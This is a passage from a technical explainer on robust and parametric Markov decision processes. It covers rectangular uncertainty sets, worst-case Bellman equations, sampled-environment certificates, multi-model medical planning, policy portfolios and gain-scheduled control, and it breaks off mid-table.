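𝒫 is the set of transition functions that nature, the imagined opponent, may choose from. In a parametric MDP, 𝒫 contains one transition function for each θ. The set is rectangular by state-action pair if nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, so that any combination of individually allowed choices is also allowed. It is rectangular by state if nature can choose separately for each state, though the probabilities of different actions in the same state may still depend on each other. The name comes from geometry, because the limits on one coordinate of a rectangle don't depend on the value of the other.

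The two kinds differ in whether nature sees the controller's action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues give an example where one number x, between 0.1 and 0.9, determines the outcome of both action a and action b. If nature sees the action, it sets x to 0.9 when the controller takes a and to 0.1 when the controller takes b, which limits the expected reward to 55. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75.

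The best-known rectangular model is the interval MDP. The engineer gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability, and nature may pick any values within the bounds, as long as the probabilities for each state and action add up to one. If the wind pushes the drone with an unknown probability p between 0.2 and 0.8, each cell gets that interval, but the model leaves out that p is the same in every cell.

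### The robust Bellman equation

Let x(s) be the best probability of reaching the target from state s that a controller can guarantee. It is 1 at the target. Under rectangularity by state-action pair, it satisfies the following equation everywhere else:

x(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · x(s′).

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that nature may choose for action a in state s. The only change from the equation for a known θ is the minimum.

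Working backwards failed for a finite list of environments because the same environment applied in every state. Under rectangularity, nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another. Once the controller has fixed a memoryless policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*. Nature's actions in each state are the allowed transition probabilities, and it aims to make the controller do badly. The computer can therefore store one number per state again.

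In an interval MDP, the minimum takes little more than sorting. Suppose an action can lead to a crash (value 0), a side cell (value 0.5) or the cell ahead (value 0.9), with these bounds:

- crash: 0.1 to 0.3
- side cell: 0.2 to 0.5
- cell ahead: 0.4 to 0.7

The worst case starts from the lower bounds, which add up to 0.7 and leave 0.3 to assign. The crash is the worst outcome, so it gets as much of this as its upper bound allows, which is 0.2. The remaining 0.1 goes to the side cell. The probabilities are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the action is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.51.

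If the set is rectangular only by state, the controller may have to randomise. The equation then takes the maximum over probability distributions on actions, and nature makes one choice for the whole state. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the best memoryless policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, although every number in the model is rational. Applying the equation repeatedly approximates such policies. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

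### What independence costs when cells share a parameter

Suppose the drone must cross two cells in a row. It gets through the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, perhaps because the obstacles are on opposite sides. The same p, between 0.2 and 0.8, applies in both cells.

The chance of crossing both cells is p(1 − p), which is lowest at either end of the range, at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the engineer treats the cells as independent, the computed worst case combines p = 0.2 in the first cell with p = 0.8 in the second. This gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a quarter of the true worst case. The error multiplies along a route, so after five such pairs of cells, the true worst case is 1,024 times the computed one.

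The figure of 0.04 is still a valid guarantee, because nature's independent choices include every choice with a shared p. But it can lead the engineer to the wrong policy. If a detour succeeds with probability 0.1 in any wind, an engineer who assumes independence picks it because 0.1 is more than 0.04, and gives up a route that succeeds with probability at least 0.16.

Treating each state's uncertainty as independent doesn't change the worst-case value if the same parameter value is worst in every state. If the drone got through each of the two cells with probability p, the worst case would be p = 0.2 in both, and both calculations would give 0.04. Independence lowers the worst-case value when a wind that is bad in one place is good in another.

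### Opponents that choose once and opponents that choose again

Uncertainty is static if nature chooses once and dynamic if it may choose again at each visit. In 2005 Garud Iyengar proved that both give the same best worst-case value if the uncertainty is rectangular by state-action pair and the agent and nature both use memoryless policies. Suilen and colleagues present this as a general lemma. The values match because nature faces an ordinary MDP against a memoryless policy, so it has a best reply that never changes.

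A controller with memory can sometimes do better against an opponent that chooses only once. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the system returns to the same junction every second step. In one environment, action 1 leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and action 2 leads to a bad state with no reward. In the other, their effects are swapped. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the guaranteed totals are as follows.

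| Controller | Nature chooses once | Nature may choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, memoryless | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Blind, with memory | 4.29 | 2.37 |

The memoryless controller chooses at random on every visit, while the one with memory chooses at random once, sees where it ends up, and takes the right action from then on. This brings its total most of the way to 4.74, the total for a controller that knows the environment from the start. If the environment can change at every visit, the first outcome doesn't help predict the next, so memory is useless.

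The uncertainty here is rectangular by state, but it contains only two environments, with none in between. We could add a third in which each action leads to the good state half the time. Neither action is better there, so there is nothing useful to learn, and no controller can guarantee more than 2.37 even if the environment is chosen only once. Memory still helps in the two original environments, but it no longer raises the worst case.

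The independence assumption can be accurate when the uncertainty is dynamic. If the wind can change between the two cells in the most damaging way, then 0.04 is the true worst case. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for memoryless policies, an opponent that sees the current state and may choose again at every step can do exactly as much damage as one that chooses independently for each state. So an interval MDP suits a wind that shifts unpredictably from minute to minute, but is often too pessimistic about one that stays the same all day.

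An opponent that must commit before it sees the current state has less power, and its problem resembles a POMDP. The best policy against it may depend on time. In one example, a time-dependent policy guarantees 5/16 (about 0.31), while the best policy that ignores time guarantees 0.30.

### When knowing θ doesn't improve the worst case

Min-max duality means that the best blind worst case equals the worst case with θ observed:

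max over π of min over θ of J(π, θ) = min over θ of max over π of J(π, θ).

Grand-Clément proves this equality for models with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, under either of these conditions:

- The set 𝒫 is compact (it includes its own boundary) and rectangular by state-action pair.
- The set 𝒫 is compact, rectangular by state, and convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members.

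The earlier example of a drone with two routes shows why the conditions matter. In a north wind, route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.2. In a south wind, the probabilities are 0.3 for route A and 0.8 for route B.

| What nature may choose | Best blind worst case | Worst case with θ observed |
|---|---|---|
| North or south | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Any mixture of north and south | 0.55 | 0.55 |
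| North or south, separately for each route | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With only two winds, the uncertainty set is rectangular by state but not convex, and observing the wind raises the worst-case success probability by 0.25. If the set also includes mixtures of the two winds, nature can choose five parts north to seven parts south. Both routes then succeed with probability 0.55, so knowing the wind doesn't help. If each route has its own wind, nature picks south for A and north for B. Always taking A is then the best policy whether or not the drone observes the winds, even if the set isn't convex.

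Duality holds when there is a policy π* and an environment P* such that P* is the worst environment for π* and π* is optimal in P*. A drone following π* in P* gains nothing from knowing which environment it is in, because its policy is already optimal there. In other environments, it may gain a lot. In the second row of the table, the blind drone that tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.55 in a pure north wind, while one that observes the wind succeeds with probability 0.90. Duality therefore justifies omitting the wind sensor only if the operator cares about nothing but the worst case.

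For a family of environments that share θ, the rectangular calculation can still help to judge a blind policy. The best worst case a blind policy can achieve is at least the guarantee from this calculation and at most the observing policy's worst case. For the original two winds, these bounds are 0.30 and 0.80, and the true value is 0.55.

### What happens without independence

The robust Bellman equation can be written for any set 𝒫 and always has a solution for discounted rewards, but that solution may not be the right answer. The equation handles each state separately, so it gives 0.04 for the two cells whether or not they share p.

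Suppose that 𝒫 is compact and convex, and that the equation for independence by state gives the right worst-case value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor. Grand-Clément shows that 𝒫 must then be rectangular by state. If 𝒫 has ties between states, the equation may still give the right value in a particular problem, as when the drone crosses both cells with probability p, but it will give the wrong value for some other choice of rewards.

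When states share parameters, the best policy can also depend on how the starting state is chosen. In one of the tutorial's examples, two states share a parameter. A controller that is certain to start in the second state should always take action 1 there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take each action half the time in the second state. No single policy, even one with memory, is best for both starting conditions. For compact convex uncertainty sets in models with at least two states and two actions, only rectangularity by state guarantees, for every reward function and discount factor, that some policy is best for all starting conditions.

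The computation becomes harder too. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general convex sets. Even evaluating the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard. This result is separate from the hardness result for finite lists of environments, because a convex set also contains all mixtures of its environments.

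A proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. A system moves between n stations along fixed one-way links and earns a reward each time it is at its starting station. The controller has no choices to make. Nature sets the probability of each link to delay the returns, but the probabilities of the links into each station must add up to one, just as those of the links out of it do. This condition ties the stations' probabilities together and keeps the average return time to at most n steps. With discounted rewards, nature lowers the total reward most if every return takes exactly n steps. That is possible only if some tour visits every station once before returning to the start. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard, so finding nature's best choice is NP-hard too.

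### Keeping some of the ties

Some models keep part of the dependence between states and are still easy to solve. Goyal and Grand-Clement build all the transition probabilities from a small number of factors, each of which is a probability distribution over next states:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ(s′), summed over the factors i.

The engineer knows the weights uᵢ(s, a), which are non-negative and add up to one, but is uncertain about the factors wᵢ. In a medical model, for example, one factor might describe recovery and another deterioration, and each combination of health state and treatment would mix the two in known proportions. If nature makes recovery less likely, it does so for every combination that uses that factor.

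Any uncertainty set can be written in this form with enough factors, so the form alone doesn't make the problem easier. The crucial assumption is that nature chooses each factor independently of the others. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that min-max duality then holds, that some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, and that an efficient algorithm can find it. This works because the damage a factor does depends only on the values of the next states it leads to. The version of wᵢ that does the most damage in one state therefore does the most damage in all of them, so requiring nature to use the same version everywhere doesn't reduce the damage it can do.

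This doesn't contradict the result that a Bellman equation requires rectangularity, because that result covers rewards that depend on the next state, while Goyal and Grand-Clement allow rewards to depend only on the current state and action. If entering a given state earned a high reward from one state and a low reward from another, the worst case might require different versions of the same factor in those two states, and the argument would fail.

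In two numerical examples, the factor model's policy did better in the worst case than a policy computed by treating each state's uncertainty as independent. It also earned more reward when the estimated probabilities were correct. But the model can't represent every shared parameter. In the two-cell example, success in the first cell takes the drone to the second, while success in the second takes it to the target. The same wind affects both cells, but their distributions over next states differ, so independent factors can't capture the dependence between them.

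*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, published in May 2026, uses the ties at an earlier stage, to narrow down θ from data. In its main example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. A message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position.

The usual way to learn an interval MDP is to compute a separate confidence interval for each transition. A position the rover has never visited gets the useless interval from 0 to 1. The new method treats each interval as a constraint on θ and keeps only the values that satisfy all of them. Suppose the data put θ₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 and θ₂ between 0.6 and 0.7. At a position that weights both channels equally, the success probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. If no θ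 satisfies all the constraints, that is evidence that the parametric model is wrong, a problem that could go unnoticed with separate intervals.

Finding the best policy for the remaining values of θ is still NP-hard in general, so the method goes back to treating the uncertainty as independent. The tightest version lets nature pick a remaining θ separately for each state and action. A faster version calculates the range of each transition formula over the remaining θ and solves the resulting interval MDP.

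The experiments used 100,000 simulated runs per problem and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the performance of the policy that is optimal in the true environment. The ordinary intervals already pool data from transitions with identical formulas.

| Problem | Ordinary intervals | Intervals narrowed through θ | Separate θ for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
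| Aircraft, 294,458 states (probability) | 0.628–0.920 | 0.754–0.850 | 0.769–0.838 |
| Mars rover, 191,868 states (probability) | 0–0.797 | 0.488–0.515 | Over 2 hours |
| Betting game, 13,500 states (expected total) | 14.4–65.3 | 25.8–28.7 | 25.8–28.7 |
| Glider, 4,757 states (expected total) | 66.4–35,254 | 75.6–76.0 | Over 2 hours |

For the rover, ordinary intervals couldn't guarantee any chance of success, while the narrowed ones guaranteed an almost 49% chance from the same data. In the aircraft problem, the narrowed intervals took about 15 minutes, compared with 11 for the ordinary ones and 74 for the tightest version. In separate tests where the controller chose its own actions while learning, the tightest version needed up to ten times fewer runs than ordinary intervals to reach the same guarantee.

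The main obstacle is the number of different formulas, because each requires solving two optimisation problems. One betting model with 185,209 formulas exceeded the two-hour limit. A variant that needs less computation bounds only the individual parameters. It narrowed the range for that model from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7, but on another problem it widened the range from 38.4–49.3 to 16.6–5,422, because it ignores how the remaining values of the parameters depend on each other.

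Narrowing the range of θ also reduces the error from assuming independence. If data showed that p in the two-cell example lay between 0.45 and 0.55, the true worst case would be 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, and the independent calculation would give 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The true figure would be about 1.2 times the computed one, instead of four times.

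## How are single policies computed, and what do they lose?

An engineer who treats each state's uncertainty as independent may reject a good route because the calculation combines winds that never blow together. Sampling avoids this. The engineer draws N values of θ from ℙ, looks for one policy that does well in all N environments, and then bounds the risk that it does worse in a new one. Rickard and colleagues state the search as

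max over π of min over i of J(π, θᵢ).

With only the N samples, the problem is a multiple-environment MDP, but a policy that performs well on the samples is only useful if it also performs well for other values of θ. That is one reason Rickard and colleagues use memoryless policies. A policy with unlimited memory could score higher on the samples, but it might overfit them and do worse in new environments.

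### Three ways to search for the policy

The simplest method turns the samples into an interval MDP. The engineer bounds each transition probability by its lowest and highest values across the samples, then solves the resulting model with the robust Bellman equation. This is fast, but it ignores how transition probabilities in different states depend on each other. As Rickard and colleagues point out, the wind may push a drone into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but it is unlikely to do both.

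Another method treats the problem as a zero-sum game. One player picks a deterministic policy, the other picks a sample, and the payoff is J(π, θᵢ). If both players may randomise, the game has an equilibrium, and the policy player's strategy in it is the best possible mixture of deterministic policies. The method needs a table with a row for every policy and a column for every sample, so it works only for tiny models. The smallest standard benchmark that Rickard and colleagues used has 153 states with two actions each, which gives about 10⁴⁶ policies.

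Their own method, subgradient ascent, avoids the table by improving one randomising policy step by step:

1. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Evaluate it in every sample and find the sample where it does worst.
3. Shift probability towards the actions that would help most in that sample.
4. Make sure that the probabilities in each state still add up to one, and repeat with a smaller step.

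In step 3, the change for action a in state s is proportional to η(s) · Q(s, a), where η(s) is the discounted share of time the system spends in s and Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking a there. Both are computed for the worst sample, so the update gives the most weight to actions that are likely to succeed in that environment, in states the system often visits.

In the earlier drone example, route A is better in a north wind and route B in a south wind. If the engineer has sampled each wind once, the interval method guarantees 0.30, while solving the game gives the fair coin, which guarantees 0.55. With subgradient ascent, if the current policy takes A with probability 0.8, it does worst in the south wind, so the algorithm makes A less likely. Once that probability falls below one half, the policy does worst in the north wind, so the algorithm makes A more likely again. The steps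 keep shrinking, so the policy settles at the fair coin.

Subgradient ascent can't always match the guarantee of the game's equilibrium, because its policies randomise separately in each state. In the earlier example with two gates, this lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.25. Rickard and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm finds even the best policy of this kind, but on a toy model small enough to solve as a game, it reached 0.332, compared with 0.333 for the equilibrium.

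### Support samples

The engineer still needs to know how well the policy will perform in a new environment. Rickard and colleagues use a theorem by Simone Garatti and Marco Campi that bounds the risk based on the number of support samples. A support sample is one whose removal alone would change the solution.

A thought experiment shows why their number matters. Draw N + 1 environments, set one aside at random, and compute a policy and its guaranteed level from the other N. If the policy reaches that level in the environment set aside, adding this environment to the calculation would change nothing. If it falls short, adding the environment would change the solution. The policy therefore fails exactly when the environment set aside is a support sample of the full set. If the full set has s support samples, the chance of this is s/(N + 1). With 200 samples, that is 0.5% for one support sample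 and about 7.5% for 15. (These are averages. A certificate has to hold with high confidence, so its bound is several times larger.)

When the controller observes θ, there is only one support sample. The guaranteed level is the lowest of the N values V(θᵢ), so only removing the worst sample can change it. A shared policy usually has more support samples, because it has to balance environments that call for different actions. In the two-route example, both samples are support samples, because without the south-wind sample the drone would always take A, and without the north-wind sample it would always take B.

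The interval method performs worst. Rickard and colleagues count every sample that supplies the lowest or highest probability of some transition. With 900 parameters and only 200 samples, almost every sample does so for at least one transition, so the bound on the risk rises to 1 and guarantees nothing.

### What the drone loses without θ

Rickard and colleagues tested the methods on a drone model much like the one in Badings and colleagues' study, with 200 sampled environments and a confidence level of 99.999%. They added a discount factor, which lowers the score of long routes, so the success levels below aren't comparable with the earlier study's 0.9 target. The table gives the results for uniformly distributed weather. It omits the game because it ran out of time on every model except the toy model.

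| | θ observed | Single policy, subgradient | Single policy, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success level | 0.301 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on the risk of missing it | 0.056 | 0.245 | 1 |
| Measured risk in new environments | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| Measured risk if the controller does not receive the new θ | 0.749 | 0.089 | 0.013 |
| Computing time in seconds | 978 | 85,719 | 238 |

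The single policy from subgradient ascent reaches about two-thirds of the observing drone's success level. In these samples, being unable to observe θ accounts for at most the missing third, since a better search or a policy with memory might recover some of it. The loss also depends on the climate. Without observing θ, the success level falls from 0.198 to 0.102 when the wind favours west, and from 0.564 to 0.444 when it favours north.

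Most of the further drop to 0.065 comes from ignoring the ties between cells. The interval policy fell below 0.065 in 1.5% of new environments, so the figure isn't just a pessimistic calculation about a good policy.

The fourth row of the table shows what happens when the observing method has to work without its measurement. Rickard and colleagues computed the best policy for one random θ and tested it on another. It missed the 0.301 level in 74.9% of cases, far more than the 5.6% in the certificate. The certificate covers only the existence of a good policy for the new θ, so the two results are consistent. The single policy had to reach only 0.195, so the 74.9% doesn't show that the mismatched policy did worse than the single one in three-quarters of environments. The test represents a complete failure of the sensor, and a slightly inaccurate reading would probably do less damage. For the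 single policies, the third and fourth rows estimate the same quantity, so the small differences between them are sampling noise.

Computing the single policy took almost 24 hours, but the engineer does this once, before deployment. The observing method took about five seconds per environment, and the operator has to repeat the calculation whenever θ changes.

On other problems, observing θ gained nothing in the worst case. In the consensus (2,2) benchmark, a small model of an agreement protocol, all three methods reached the same level, 0.967. Using a policy computed for the wrong θ raised the measured risk only from 0.004 to 0.008. The certified risk bounds still differed, at 0.056 for the observing method, 0.187 for subgradient ascent and 1 for intervals. A single policy can therefore have a weaker guarantee even when it performs just as well.

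The certificate for subgradient ascent also has a theoretical weakness, because Garatti and Campi's theorem applies to the exact solution of the sampled problem, while the algorithm returns an approximation whose accuracy nobody has proved. There is no sign that this caused problems in the drone tests, where the measured risks were always well below the bounds.

### Certifying a policy on fresh environments

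An engineer can avoid counting support samples by holding out some sample environments. Schnitzer and colleagues find the policy using a training set of environments, then fix it and test it on a separate verification set. The policy's guaranteed level is its worst result on the verification set. Only one sample determines that level, just as when θ is observed, so the bound on the risk is tight again however the engineer found the policy.

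The split may lower the guaranteed level. In the drone test above, the single policy fell below 0.195 in roughly 8% of new environments. A verification set of 200 would probably include about 16 of these, and the guaranteed level would drop to the policy's result in the worst of them. The engineer would get a risk bound of 0.056 instead of 0.245, but for a lower level.

Schnitzer and colleagues also drop the assumption that the engineer knows the transition probabilities of the sample environments. The engineer has only recorded trajectories from each one, as if someone had flown the drone on several hundred different days and logged its flights without measuring the wind. They use the logs from each verification environment to build an interval MDP that contains the true probabilities with confidence 1 − γ. The policy's worst-case performance in that interval MDP is then a lower bound on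 its performance in the verification environment itself.

The certificate can now be wrong because the verification set is unrepresentative or because some of the lower bounds are incorrect. In the experiments, γ is 0.0001 and most problems have 300 verification environments. The chance that all 300 lower bounds are correct is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. But the chance that at least 299 are correct is 99.96%. The theorem therefore allows for a few incorrect bounds by counting those environments as failures, which raises the bound on the risk. At 99% confidence, that bound would be 0.015 if the 300 environments were known exactly, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues report 0.027.

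Schnitzer and colleagues found policies in two ways. One merges the interval MDPs of all the training environments, as in the interval method above. The other is robust meta-reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error and focuses on the training environments where the policy does worst. The table shows the better policy for each problem. They measured the risks on 1,000 new environments.

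| Problem | True worst case in the samples | Certified level | Risk bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Betting game (expected total) | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Firewire protocol (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
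| Chain (expected total, lower is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

The certified levels are within about 1% of the true ones, so not knowing the transition probabilities cost very little here. But Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million trajectories from each of 600 environments. That is feasible in a simulator and out of the question with a real drone. (Their drone model has 15 parameters instead of 900, so its 0.71 says nothing about how their method would do on the problem above.)

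An engineer who finds the guaranteed performance too low can accept more risk to raise it. If one of the 300 verification days had an exceptional storm, that day alone sets the guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that discards the k worst environments and uses performance in the next worst as the guarantee. For the drone, discarding five raises the risk bound from 0.027 to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075. The measured risks were 0.023 and 0.057, respectively. The engineer should choose k before looking at the results, because the stated confidence doesn't hold if they compare several values and pick the most attractive.

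### One plan for several expert models

In medicine, the uncertainty is often about which of a few competing models is right. Published calculators can give different estimates of the same patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke, and a treatment plan that is optimal under one may be poor under another. A doctor can't tell which calculator is right, so the plan has to work without that information.

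Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, look for one plan that does well on average across the models. Each model m has a weight λₘ, which may be a probability or simply a measure of how much the planner trusts it, and the goal is to maximise

Σ λₘ · J(π, m), summed over the models m.

The plan can depend only on the patient's current state and the time, so it is no harder for the doctor to follow than a plan based on one model. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard.

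The standard exact method is an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable x(t, s, a) equals 1 if the plan prescribes action a in state s at time t, and 0 otherwise. Each model also has its own variables vₘ(t, s) for the expected reward from then on, which must satisfy

vₘ(t, s) ≤ rₘ(s, a) + Σ Pₘ(s, a, s′) · vₘ(t + 1, s′) + M · (1 − x(t, s, a)),

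where rₘ is the reward in model m, the sum runs over the next states s′, and M is a very large number. If the plan prescribes a, the last term is zero and vₘ can't exceed what a really earns in model m. If it doesn't, M makes the constraint irrelevant. The same x appears in the constraints of every model, which forces them all to share one plan.

The large M also makes the programme slow to solve. Solvers begin by allowing fractions, such as x = 0.5 for each of two actions. Half of M is still huge, so neither constraint limits vₘ, and the solver's upper bound is far above what any real plan could achieve.

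The branch-and-bound search of Steimle and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't need M. With a limit of five minutes per problem, it solved 409 of 480 machine-maintenance problems to within 1% of the optimum. The integer programme and a refined version of it each solved 50.

These were small problems, with four to eight states, actions and time steps. In the worst case, the running time of branch and bound grows linearly with the number of models but exponentially with the number of states multiplied by the number of time steps. With four actions and four time steps, one extra state can multiply the running time by 4⁴ = 256. Adding another expert's model therefore adds little computation compared with adding states to describe the patient in more detail.

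For larger problems, the planner needs an approximation. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* develops fast approximations with error bounds and applies the approach to managing blood pressure and cholesterol. The case study combines conflicting published models of cardiovascular risk with several models of how the disease develops.

In a doctoral dissertation on these problems, Steimle analyses a fast approximation that works backwards in time. For each state and time, it calculates the value of every action in each model, picks the action with the highest weighted average, and then updates each model's value separately. This isn't exact because it uses the original weights everywhere. The pessimistic model is more likely to be right for a patient who has reached a severe state, so it should get more weight there.

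On randomly generated problems, the approximation nevertheless lost less than 0.01% on average and 1.0% at worst, while solving a single MDP with averaged probabilities lost 3.5% on average and 51.9% at worst. Steimle proves that when there are two models, a doctor can give one more weight without making the approximation's plan perform worse in that model.

Steimle also measured what a planner loses by ignoring the patient's history. On 120 very small random problems, allowing the plan to use the history improved the result by less than 0.1% on average and by less than 2% in every case. Finding a plan that uses the history took up to 19 minutes for a problem with two states and five time steps. For 2,800 larger problems, Steimle compared the best plan that ignores the history with an upper bound on the result of any plan. The gap averaged 0.46% and never exceeded 5.01%.

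These losses are much smaller than the drone's. The random problems have few time steps, and the transition probabilities of all the models come from the same uniform distribution, so there is little to learn and little time to use it. The loss can be much larger, as in Steimle's own counterexample, where the right final action depends on which state the system passed through earlier. With two equally weighted models, a plan with memory earns 1 and the best plan without it earns 0.5. In the machine-maintenance tests, too, larger differences between the models made it matter more whether the planner maximised the average, maximised the worst case or minimised regret.

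### A few policies instead of one

When one policy loses too much and the controller can't observe θ, the engineer can prepare several policies and let the controller find out which works best. Engelen and colleagues call this a portfolio and judge it by its regret, assuming that the controller ends up using the best member:

max over θ of [V(θ) − max over π in the portfolio of J(π, θ)].

They illustrate it with an actuator, such as a motor, that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The controller compensates by choosing a setting c from 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is 1/2, which has a regret of 1/4 when p is 0 or 1. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 has a regret of at most 1/16, and one of five evenly spaced settings has at most 1/64.

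Finding the best portfolio for a realistic model is extremely hard. Even checking that a given portfolio's regret stays below some limit is as hard as deciding whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real numbers, and this remains true when the uncertainty at different states is independent. Engelen and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. For a model with two parameters, they

1. divide the parameter range into a grid of 100 cells and compute the best policy for the middle of each;
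2. estimate the regret of each of these policies in every cell;
3. group together policies that do well and badly in the same cells;
4. keep one typical policy from each group.

They tested this on a drone facing an unknown wind and an unknown risk of losing height, and on a data centre's climate controller. The drone's score is its discounted probability of landing, and the data centre's is a total of energy costs and penalties, with a maximum size of 2,080. The table shows the largest regret among 1,000 sampled values of θ, averaged over three repetitions.

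| Policies in the portfolio | Drone, 98 states | Drone, 1,813 states | Data centre, 330 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

For the large drone problem, a second policy removes most of the regret because the layout offers two routes with different dangers. The main danger is wind in the low corridor and losing height on the higher route, and one policy can't suit both conditions.

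The figures probably make the portfolios look somewhat better than they are. The 1,000 samples may miss the worst θ, so the true regret can be higher. The policy in the first row is also the most typical candidate, not necessarily the best. In the small drone problem, another single policy scored 0.039 on the approximate measure that Engelen and colleagues use to compare candidates, so some of the improvement from adding a second policy may come from a poor choice of the first. The portfolios also contain only deterministic policies, and a single randomised policy might have had less regret.

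During operation, the controller has to find out which policy in the set is best. Engelen and colleagues use a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each policy and tries the policy whose range has the highest upper end. They ran it in 90 randomly chosen data-centre environments, with 100 steps per trial. With ten policies, UCB had identified the best one in only about half of the environments after 10,000 trials. The policy it recommended was still almost as good as the best one, because its errors were mainly between policies that performed about equally well.

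If each step lasted a minute, UCB's 10,000 trials would take almost two years, and θ would have to stay constant throughout. The regret in the table leaves out what the controller loses while trying the wrong policies, which for a drone could include crashes. UCB is slow partly because it uses only the total reward of each trial. A controller that also counted how often its cooling commands worked could estimate θ directly and would probably need far fewer trials to pick the policy that suits that θ.

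## How do control engineers choose between scheduled and fixed controllers?

Engineers faced unknown parameters long before anyone modelled them with MDPs. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (2025) traces one line of work back at least to the aircraft autopilots of the 1950s. An aircraft responds differently to the same control movement at different speeds and altitudes. Control theory calls such a system a plant and describes it with continuous quantities instead of a list of states. The most basic goal is to stabilise the plant, which means bringing its state x to zero (the desired condition) from wherever it starts.

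Gain scheduling assumes that the controller can measure θ. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, describe the usual procedure. The engineer picks several operating points, designs a linear controller for each, and interpolates the controllers' settings, or gains, between them. Jet engines, submarines and aircraft all use controllers of this kind. Linear parameter-varying (LPV) control also relies on measuring θ, but it designs the whole schedule at once from a model such as

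dx/dt = A(θ)x + B(θ)u,

where u is the control input and the matrices A and B depend on θ. *Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) makes the requirement explicit by listing the measurement of θ at every step among its assumptions.

Robust and adaptive controllers are both parameter-blind. In robust control, engineers look for one fixed controller that works for every θ in a given range. Adaptive control changes the controller during operation in response to the plant's behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes an indirect form, which estimates θ and redesigns the controller to match, from a direct form, which adjusts the controller's settings without estimating θ.

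Measuring θ can make control much simpler. In an example from *Gain Scheduling*, lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, a controller regulates the concentration of liquid flowing through a pipe and a mixing tank. Halving the flow doubles both the delay in the pipe and the time the tank takes to respond. If the controller measures the flow and acts once per fixed volume of liquid rather than at fixed time intervals, the equations are the same at every flow rate, so one set of gains works for all of them.

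### A plant with one unknown number

Suppose the next state is θx + u, where x is the current state and u is the control input. A controller with fixed gain k applies u = −kx, so the next state is (θ − k)x. The state shrinks to zero only if θ − k lies strictly between −1 and 1. A fixed gain therefore works for a range of θ only if every value in the range lies within 1 of k, so the range must be narrower than 2.

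For θ from 0.5 to 2.0, a fixed gain of k = 1.25 shrinks the state by at least a quarter at each step. For θ from 0 to 3, no fixed gain stabilizes the system across the whole range, and even the best compromise, k = 1.5, multiplies the state by 1.5 per step at either end. A controller that measures θ can apply u = −θx and bring the state to zero in one step.

If θ is constant and there is no noise, a blind controller can find θ in one step. Starting from a nonzero state x₀, it applies any input u₀, observes x₁, and calculates θ = (x₁ − u₀)/x₀. It then applies −θx₁ and reaches zero one step later than a controller given θ from the start.

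This fails if θ may jump between 0 and 3 at every step. The controller must choose u before observing the current θ, so the next state will be either u or 3x + u. These are 3|x| apart, so at least one is at least 1.5|x| from zero. If an opponent always picks the θ that puts the next state farther from zero, the state grows by a factor of at least 1.5 per step and is at least 57 times its original size after ten steps.

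The proof holds however the controller chooses u, so neither memory nor a nonlinear rule can help. Randomising doesn't help either, because the two possible distances from zero add up to at least 3|x| for every u. More generally, if θ may jump anywhere within a range of width W, the worst-case growth factor is at least W/2. A fixed gain at the middle of the range achieves that factor, so no blind controller has a smaller worst-case growth factor.

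| Behaviour of θ | Fixed gain | Blind controller with memory | Measured θ |
|---|---|---|---|
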